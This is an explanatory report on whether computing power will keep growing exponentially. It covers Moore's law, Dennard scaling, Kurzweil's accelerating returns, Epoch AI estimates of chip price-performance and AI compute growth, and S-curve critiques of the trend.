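# Will computing power keep growing exponentially, or stall for want of supporting sciences?

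## What does it mean to say that computing power grows exponentially, and why might that stop?

Computing power is the amount of calculation that machines can carry out in a given time. It has grown roughly exponentially for about a century, through several changes of technology, while the price of a calculation has fallen. This growth matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers have improved AI systems largely by training them with more computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research institute, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many forecasts assume that computing power will keep growing as it has. Critics object that a long record of growth does not guarantee more growth, and that better hardware depends on physics, materials science, optics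 and other fields, any of which may fail to produce the advances needed for the next step.

### Transistors, chips and operations

The basic part of a computer is the transistor, an electrical switch with no moving parts. The physicist Richard Jones describes the common type in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. Current runs through a channel of treated silicon between two contacts. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a metal electrode above it, called the gate, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. A handful of these switches can compare two binary digits, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, now billions of them, and their wiring.

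Computing speed is usually measured in operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Because longer numbers take more work, the database researcher Jim Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of binary digits in each operation in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999). Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* rates current AI chips with the same formula.

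A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose a chip performs one billion operations per second, and a successor twice as fast appears every two years. After ten years the speed is 32 billion operations per second, and after twenty it is 1,024 billion. If each successor instead added one billion, the speed after twenty years would be 11 billion. The formula for exponential growth is P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T), where P₀ is the starting level and T is the doubling time. In a slowdown, T gets longer. If T were four years, the speed after twenty years would be only 32 billion. In a stall, the growth rate falls to near zero and stays there.

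### Moore's law

The best-known observation of this kind comes from Gordon Moore, who in 1965 directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package across them, so each component costs less. But a crowded chip is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so past a certain point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the projection on a line through five points. Moore called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain". In a later talk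 to chip engineers, *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003), he recalled that he had never expected the projection to be precise and had wanted to persuade people that chips would be the cheap way to make electronics.

The forecast held. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analysed the sources of the growth. Between 1959 and 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Little waste remained, so Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. The other two sources showed no sign of weakening. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about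 two by the end of the decade. In 2003 he admitted that the slowdown had in fact begun at once, because a promising kind of memory chip had not worked out.

"Moore's law" now usually means the 1975 version, which Intel's *Press Kit* describes as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". (The popular figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House's estimate for processor performance.) Whether the law still holds can depend on the condition about cost. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, the industry analyst Hutcheson (2025) pronounced it dead because the cost of each unit of silicon area was rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

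### Dennard scaling

A transistor count doesn't measure how fast the transistors switch or how much heat they give off. As Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out, if engineers kept adding transistors to a chip, it would eventually melt unless each transistor gave off less heat. At IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor without running into this problem, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

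Their rule divides the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of the added elements in the silicon by κ. The current then falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² as much power. It also takes up 1/κ² as much area, so power per unit of area stays the same. The switching delay falls by a factor of κ. With κ = 2, four transistors fit in the area of one, each runs twice as fast, and the silicon gets no hotter. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5, shrinking the channel from five micrometres to one, and the measured currents and voltages fell about as predicted.

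For some thirty years chip makers thus got more and faster transistors from the same step. Jones, on Soft Machines, estimates that computer power grew about 50% a year between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, more than a thousandfold in all. Dennard scaling failed around 2005, when heat became the limiting factor. Moore's law continued for many years after that, so transistor counts kept rising, but new transistors no longer brought the same gains in speed.

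### Three meanings of computing power

"Computing power" can refer to three quantities, and people can easily switch between them in the middle of an argument. Chip quality is what a single chip can do, measured in operations per second or per unit of energy. Price-performance is the computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Installed compute is the total computing power of all chips in use.

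Price-performance is a chip's performance divided by its price, so it grows more slowly than performance when chips get more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the recent GB300 from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, or roughly 37 times as much performance per dollar. The compute that buyers add in a given quarter equals the money they spend multiplied by price-performance, so it can grow quickly even while chips hardly improve, if spending rises fast enough.

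This happened in 2023 and early 2024. Price-performance rose by only about 6% a year, but the quarterly figures from Epoch AI add up to about $3.8 billion of AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024, both in 2025 dollars. The compute sold per quarter therefore grew more than sevenfold, almost entirely because buyers spent more. Later the pattern turned round. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips came to dominate purchases, and price-performance began to double roughly every year. Over the same period growth in the compute sold per quarter eased, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An observer who followed only price-performance would have reported a sharp acceleration; one who followed only sales would have reported a slowdown. Neither would have noticed much wrong with installed compute,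 which tripled in 2025 by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. (That estimate counts in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.)

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The boldest case for continued growth concerns price-performance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines, beginning with the equipment of the 1890 United States census. He found that the growth long predated the chip and continued through five technologies, or paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Growth also seemed to be speeding up. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about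 every year by 2001. Gray had published a similar graph two years earlier, with the same final rate but a doubling only every seven years before the transistor.

Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, bringing Moore's law to an end. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as the method exhausts its potential. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that a new paradigm takes over each time, so that the separate S-curves join into one continuing exponential. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the next paradigm.

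Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to feedback, which he put into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, since better knowledge gives better machines, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better machines help people learn. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. If the model also includes an exponentially growing budget, the growth rate rises over time.

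Much depends on the second assumption, because W has to include the physics and chemistry that chip making requires, and the model assumes that all of it accumulates in step with computing power. The equations don't allow for a problem in materials science that faster computers do little to solve. Kurzweil considered the objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space. He replied that technology's resources are "relatively unbounded", because each generation of tools helps make the next and human ingenuity keeps finding new options. This reply addresses a shortage of ideas or tools more clearly than a delay in one particular science.

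### The supporting-science argument

The argument that growth may stop for want of supporting sciences can accept Kurzweil's history. It has four steps:

1. Past growth, however long it has lasted, does not guarantee future growth.
2. Each further gain in hardware needs new results from other sciences, such as solid-state physics, materials science, optics, plasma physics and chemistry.
3. Those sciences need not deliver the results by the time that hardware makers need them.
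4. Growth in computing power may therefore stall when one of them fails to deliver, until someone overcomes the obstacle.

No single author makes this whole argument. It combines remarks by several people, some of whom would not have accepted the conclusion.

Moore gave the best-known versions of step 1. He told engineers in 2003 that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever", and he put it more bluntly in the interview *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* (2005): "The nature of exponentials is that you push them out and eventually disaster happens." Gray made the same point with gut bacteria, which double every 20 minutes until something stops them. These remarks establish that growth must end at some time, but on their own they give no reason to expect trouble in any particular decade.

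The same 2003 talk illustrates how step 2 depends on other sciences, in this case optics and materials science. To print the finer lines that smaller transistors need, the industry wanted to use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light it was using. Practically every material absorbs this light, and so does air, so Moore explained that the machines would have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror would need some 88 layers and a surface more exact than that of the Hubble telescope's mirror.

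The nearest source for step 3 is the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of the "singularity", the idea that technological progress will run away from human control. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, remarked that the chip industry was nervously wondering whether nanotechnology could prolong Moore's law, while believers in the singularity took this for granted. He also gave a medical example with the same structure as the supporting-science argument. A "lab on a chip" can take many measurements from one drop of blood, but doctors can do little with the data without large advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology. There is some reason to think that sciences do not speed up merely because computers do. West Texas A&M University (2013) cautioned on a science Q&A page that raw computing power does not by itself produce advances elsewhere. Gray noticed the gap within computer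 science, where the technology was doubling every 18 months and the research literature only every five years.

The conclusion has weaker support among these authors. Gray came close to it, saying that the industry had kept up its doubling by "inventing its way around each successive barrier" and that if the inventing stopped, the growth would stop the next day. The LessWrong Wiki's *Moore's law*, from an online community with a long interest in AI, allows that a change of technology could delay Moore's law temporarily. Moore disagreed that growth would stop suddenly. Asked in 2003 what would happen if the law hit a wall, he replied that none of the problems was "an abrupt wall" and that progress would tail off gracefully.

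Step 4 is a conditional claim, with no date for the stall and no particular missing result as its cause. The stall ends when the missing result arrives, but even a temporary stall would have a lasting effect. If computing power doubles every two years, pauses for six, and then resumes its old pace, it stays at one eighth of the level the earlier trend would have reached.

Whether one late science stalls growth or only slows it depends on whether other sources of growth can make up for it. In Moore's 1975 analysis, clever design had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines, and it was running out. But the other two alone had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years, so losing the largest source meant slower growth rather than a stall. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light source, the vacuum chamber and the rest of the machine can't print anything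 without the mirrors. The argument for a stall is strongest where hardware makers need every one of several results and have no alternative.

It also affects the three kinds of computing power unequally. A missing result in optics or materials science directly affects chip quality, and therefore price-performance, though cheaper manufacturing can still improve price-performance. Installed compute is affected least, because buyers can keep adding existing kinds of chips as long as they have the money, manufacturers can make enough chips, and there is enough electricity to run them.

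## How fast is computing power growing now?

At the end of 2026, computing power is still growing exponentially, but the rate depends heavily on the measure. The computation used to train the largest AI models doubles about every five months, while the number of transistors on an ordinary processor doubles roughly every three years.

### Ordinary processors

Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most computers, have the longest record. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, compared the average number of transistors on each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The average could also fall behind because makers released more small processors, even if the largest ones kept up. But Pat Gelsinger, then the chief executive of Intel, also suggested in 2023 that transistor counts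 were doubling only about every three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*. At that rate, counts grow tenfold in a decade, compared with 32-fold if they double every two years.

The graph comes from a new database of processors that Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, is building with colleagues at MIT. MIT first planned to launch the database between late 2024 and early 2025. Koomey later announced a launch at a supercomputing conference in November 2026, but there was no sign of a public release as of early December.

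In 2010 Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016 Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. This reduced the growth in efficiency over a decade from about 83-fold to about 14-fold. The slowdown fits the failure of Dennard scaling.

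Supercomputer efficiency has grown at the slower rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient machine performed 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 and 65.39 billion in 2023, which is a doubling about every two and a half years. Efficiency improved faster for a few years after 2019, as machines built around graphics chips climbed the ranking, but barely changed in the latest lists.

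### AI chips

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that carry out many calculations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of GPU progress in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure, once for all the chips and once for only the fastest chip of each year. One of the colleagues, Neil Thompson, also belongs to the team behind MIT's database.

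A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. It can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer binary digits, or bits. As Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains, longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones.

| Measure | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Growth per year, fastest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
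| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% |
| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years | 58% |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers (chips with many 64-bit units) | 40% | 2.1 years | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 23% |
| Power draw | 5% | about 15 years | 9% |

The growth in 16-bit speed is close to that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held. But in the 1990s speed rose with little increase in price or power use, while Nvidia's fastest chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and its price doubled every 3.4 years.

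These are also peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its memory can supply data fast enough. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, has grown far more slowly than peak speed, so programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have sped up by much less than the 16-bit figure.

### Sources of the gains

Some of this progress comes from shorter number formats rather than smaller transistors. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast without better transistors. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and has since gone down to 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to use 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016, so the growth in their 16-bit figure includes the gain from switching from 32 bits to 16.

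"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPU performance more than doubles every two years. Some popular versions compare the 16-bit speed of an old chip with the 4-bit speed of a new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and that the number of bits cannot keep falling. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1.

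A third source is specialised circuits. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added "tensor cores", each of which performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. Together with the 16-bit hardware, they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

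Specialisation leaves less silicon for other uses. Scientists who simulate the weather or the behaviour of materials often need 64-bit numbers, but the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025 AMD's best chip was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. Forecasters can ignore this loss if they are concerned only with AI, but not if they are making claims about computing power in general.

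The fourth source is more silicon per product. The equipment that prints chips can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached that limit. With the Blackwell generation of 2024, the company began joining separate pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package that works as a single GPU. Epoch AI's sales data count a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s. The B200 contains two dies, each about as large as the H100's only one, so each die does roughly 1.26 times the work of an H100. Two years of progress in AI chips therefore came largely from doubling the silicon in the package. The B200 also draws 1.7 times the power and costs about one and a half times as much. This comparison understates what smaller transistors can contribute, because Nvidia made both chips with closely related manufacturing processes.

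The contributions of the four sources are hard to separate precisely, because they depend on one another. Tensor cores, for example, are made of transistors, and designers had room for them only because transistors had shrunk. The effect on energy efficiency is easier to see. Among the fastest Nvidia chips, 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the original rate of Koomey's law. Supercomputer rankings, which test 64-bit arithmetic, show efficiency doubling about every two and a half years. AI hardware has thus avoided much of the slowdown in general computing, partly through methods that designers can use only once or a few times.

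### What a dollar buys

Performance per dollar has also kept growing. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The growth came in bursts, mainly with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

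The 49% figure gives little reason to think that growth has sped up, because two other estimates lie within its confidence interval. For GPUs used in machine learning, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* had earlier found a doubling time of 2.07 years, or about 40% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41% a year for 16-bit speed per dollar since 2007, without adjusting for inflation. The methods differ, but together the estimates suggest that the performance per dollar of AI hardware has grown fairly steadily for well over a decade.

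The newer estimate may even be somewhat too high. Epoch AI counts operations times bits, as Gray did, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This correction works if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. But on the B300, Nvidia's newest chip of 2025, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly triples the speed, from 4,500 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

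Whether this chip offers better value therefore depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI rates a B300 as equal to the older B200, but a B300 costs $43,000 and a B200 $37,000, so buyers get less for their money. In the price-performance series, however, the B300's generation delivers about a third more per dollar. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers do get that gain, but others have so far gained less than 49% a year.

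Profit margins also affect price-performance. By the same measure, Google's TPU v6e, a chip the company designed for its own AI work, delivered about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's best chip in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Price-performance could therefore rise for a while without scientific progress if Nvidia cut its margins or buyers moved to cheaper designs.

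### How much compute the industry adds

The compute sold per quarter has doubled about every nine months (2.5-fold a year) since the sixfold growth of 2023, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The estimates are based on company revenues, disclosures and analysts' reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. They count chips ready for installation, some of which take months to come into use.

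In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher figure, 3.3-fold a year, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It was higher mainly because it came from fitting a single line to quarterly sales since 2022, which averaged the unusually fast growth of 2023 with slower growth in the years around it. Nvidia and Google together sold the equivalent of about 117,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and about 693,000 in the first quarter of 2024.

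A gap in the data probably made the trend line a little steeper still. Figures for AMD, Huawei and Amazon began only in 2024, so their existing sales were counted as growth when they were added. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal and put these makers' share at under 10% in early 2024, but the entries in its own table for that quarter add up to about 25%.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026. By contrast, shipments of Google's chips through the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their combined compute doubled to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. These figures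 cover only one quarter and one supplier, so they cannot show whether growth has slowed overall.

Over a longer period, 2023 looks like the exception. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold may therefore be a return to the earlier pace after the rush that followed ChatGPT, rather than a sign of a technical obstacle.

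Installed compute responds to changes in sales growth with a delay. Suppose sales in four successive years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, growing sixfold at first and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. The total rises from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5 units, so it still grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth. This is one reason installed compute could triple in 2025 although sales were growing more slowly. Installed compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the consumption of New York City.

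### Better chips and more spending

The compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, so spending grows about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49). The compute sold now doubles every nine months, but it would double about every 21 months if spending stayed flat and about every 16 months if price-performance did.

The division is rough, because the two rates cover different periods and count operations differently. As a direct check, Epoch AI's figures show that buyers spent about $22.4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, or growth of 1.76-fold a year. By both methods, spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth.

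The average hides a change, however. Spending in the fourth quarter rose about 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024 and only about 1.6-fold between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's revenue from computing products slowed in a similar way: it grew 3.4-fold in the financial year that ended in January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the next, by the figures that Epoch AI collected. In 2025 the arrival of Blackwell made up for much of the slower growth in spending. Had the new generation come a year late, compute sold would have grown much more slowly. (Whether spending can go on rising is a question about money, factories and electricity as much as about chips.)

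A similar split appears in the largest single installations. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, because each year their owners used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019; by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips by November 2026.

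### Training compute

The computation used to train a leading language model is growing fastest, at fivefold a year, with a confidence interval of four- to sixfold according to Epoch AI. It is measured as the total number of operations for one task, whereas the earlier figures were rates per second. The trend follows the five largest models at any time and amounts to a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

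Developers achieve this fivefold yearly growth in training computation by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so the computation that a dollar of training buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year (five divided by 3.5), close to the growth in price-performance. Most of the remaining growth comes from higher spending.

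Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the largest runs use a rising share of the world's AI compute or last longer. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models, so there has been room for this. But with training compute growing fivefold a year and the supply growing 2.5-fold, the share has to double every year if runs stay the same length. If the largest run used 2% of the world's AI compute now, the largest run would need all of it in less than six years.

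## Does a long run of exponential growth justify expecting more?

Step 1 of the supporting-science argument is that past growth does not guarantee future growth. This is true of every trend, including those nobody doubts, so it gives no particular reason to doubt that computing power will keep growing. The stronger claim that past growth is no evidence about future growth would give such a reason, but it is false. Anyone who had predicted at the start of each decade since the 1960s that computing power would stop growing would have been wrong every time. It is harder to say how much evidence a long trend provides.

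The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened on all of n occasions, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, though at varying rates, in each of the six decades after 1965. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 7/8 chance that exponential growth continues through the seventh decade and a 7/10 chance that it continues through the ninth.

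The rule treats decades like draws from an urn, where earlier draws don't change the underlying odds. Computing may be different, because if transistors can only become so small, each decade of shrinking brings the industry closer to the limit. A long run of growth would then be a reason to expect growth to end.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

In exponential growth, a quantity P grows at a rate proportional to its size: dP/dt = rP. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, adds a ceiling C:

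dP/dt = rP(1 − P/C)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the added term as an effect, such as overcrowding, that starts very small and eventually dominates. The solution is P(t) = C/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where C is the ceiling and t₀ is the time at which P reaches half of it. Its early growth matches the exponential E(t) = C × e^(r(t − t₀)). If f = P/C is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, then P/E = 1 − f, so the S-curve lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction f.

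The table applies this to a technology that at first doubles every two years.

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Doublings left | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.02 years | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2 years | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.7 years | 2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 20 years | 0.15 | already passed |

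When computing power reaches 10% of the ceiling, an observer with fifty years of records has seen about 25 doublings and only 3.3 remain, yet the latest figure is just 10% below the exponential curve. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) assembles long cost records in which the yearly change in the cost of a transistor typically differed from its average by about a quarter. An ordinary year's variation would therefore hide a 10% gap. Six years after computing power reached 10% of the ceiling, its growth rate would be half the original value, and after another six it would be a tenth.

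A long run of growth rules out every ceiling below the present level, but it can't distinguish between the ceilings above it, because growth so far would look nearly the same under any of them. Suppose the ceiling was initially thought equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60 doublings. After 30 doublings, the chance that it lies within the next 3.3 doublings (about a tenfold increase) is 3.3/30, or 11%. If the original range had been 0 to 40 doublings, the chance would be 33%. This chance depends on how high the ceiling could be, which has to be estimated from physics and engineering.

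### Modis and the case for S-curves

Kurzweil's most persistent critic on this point is the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis has said that he has probably fitted more logistic curves, or S-curves, than anyone in history. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes their dispute as almost entirely about whether human progress follows an exponential or is in the middle of an S-curve.

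According to *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014), Modis expects computers to level off after 2045 at a value of 10²⁵, while Kurzweil predicts 10⁵⁰ and above. But this gap concerns the distant future, and even Modis's forecast leaves room for a great deal of growth before then.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports a test of the two views. About twenty years earlier, Modis had tried to measure the complexity of the universe through 28 milestones in its history. If milestones had kept arriving at an exponential pace, five new ones should have appeared since. Modis finds none, and expects the next two around 2033 and 2078. The test is useful because it compares a forecast with later events, but the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and someone else might well include large language models. The test also has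 little bearing on computing power. The 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew nearly 500-fold between 2007 and 2025.

*Making AI Inevitable* adds that a belief in S-curves deserves as much scrutiny as a belief in exponentials. One practical reason is that there are many kinds of S-curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, distinguishes symmetric curves such as the logistic from asymmetric and flexible ones. Before growth has visibly slowed, several of these curves may fit the data about equally well but imply very different ceilings, so a forecaster who fits one at that stage is largely assuming the ceiling.

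### Exponential growth as a succession of S-curves

Kurzweil's chain of S-curves continues only if companies move to a new technology when growth in the old one begins to flatten. They have done this within the chip era too. The clock speed of personal computers rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz because of heat. Chip makers responded by putting two or more processors, called cores, on each chip. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) similarly models the development of AI as a series of logistic curves.

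The new technology may be worse in some respects. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores the chip has. Programs that apply the same steps to large amounts of data are much easier to divide, and growth has continued mainly for them.

A succession of S-curves also needs growth outside the chip. Faster processors are of little use if memory, connections and cooling don't keep up. Makers also need an expanding market to pay for new factories, whose cost has doubled about every four years (Rock's law). Cheaper computers bring in more users, whose money pays for the next generation. This feedback helps explain why growth lasted so long, but it can't by itself produce a successor technology when one is needed.

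A technology that starts with a two-year doubling time goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in less than 13 years. Growth hardly pauses if a successor is ready early in that period, but it is very slow for several years if the successor arrives at the end.

The historical record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because Kurzweil's century of data covers five technologies and so only four changeovers. By Laplace's rule, four successes out of four give a 5/6 chance that the next changeover also succeeds. Jumps within the chip era add more cases, though they were smaller. Whether the next technology arrives in time also depends on results in physics and materials science, and the supporting-science argument is that those results may not come.

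### Did computing power really grow exponentially?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi denied that there was an exponential trend to explain, which the debate so far takes for granted. He argued that Moore's law had no end in sight because "it never was valid".

Tuomi fitted curves to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found very uneven growth. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months in the period after the 80386 of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. He also tested the popular version of Moore's law, in which the count doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, so that rate implies about 1.5 billion by 2000. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million.

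The same numbers fit Moore's own 1975 version much better. Doubling every two years implies about 52 million transistors in 2000, only a quarter more than the actual number after 29 years. The actual average doubling time was 24.5 months.

This close match depends partly on the choice of end point. In 1997 the Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors, while the two-year rule implies 18 million. Intel then began to put more fast memory, which packs transistors far more densely, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. This alone raised one Celeron processor's transistor count from 7.5 million to 19 million within a few months of 1998. The choice of dates is just as flexible. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if the graph shows when chips became available, but perhaps in 1983 if it shows when shipments peaked. With a doubling every two years, transistor counts would grow by a factor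 of 11 over those seven years.

Tuomi's evidence on prices is mixed. He quoted estimates that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34% a year in the early 1990s and by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He concluded that even in the last period prices halved only every 24 months, but that is the doubling time for a price that rises by 41% a year. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, which is faster than even the popular 18-month version of Moore's law. Tuomi also cited an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that prices fell by only 17% a year over nearly the same period, which means halving in about 45 months. Estimates this far apart seem to support Tuomi's more modest conclusion that economists did not know how to measure the quality-adjusted price of computers.

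Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looks accurate because it is really "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession". In 1965 it described the cheapest chips to make. By the early 1980s engineers treated it as a rule about memory chips, and processors, which had fewer transistors, no longer appeared on the graph. The industry also used the law to set production goals, so its success was partly self-fulfilling. Such goals can keep companies investing in research but can't ensure that the research succeeds.

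Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi, and Tuomi answered it. Much of Tuomi's evidence doesn't bear on Kurzweil's main case, which rests on price-performance. Transistor counts could grow irregularly while price-performance rose fairly smoothly over a century. Tuomi also objected that heavier software had used up much of the extra speed. That matters for how fast a word processor opens, but less for forecasts of AI, because AI developers use the additional calculations directly.

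### Did Kurzweil choose his data selectively?

Kurzweil's graph shows 49 of the thousands of machines people have built, so he may have chosen ones that lay close to a smooth curve. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Hutter calls Kurzweil a master of such plots but warns of data selection, a point he credits to his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber.

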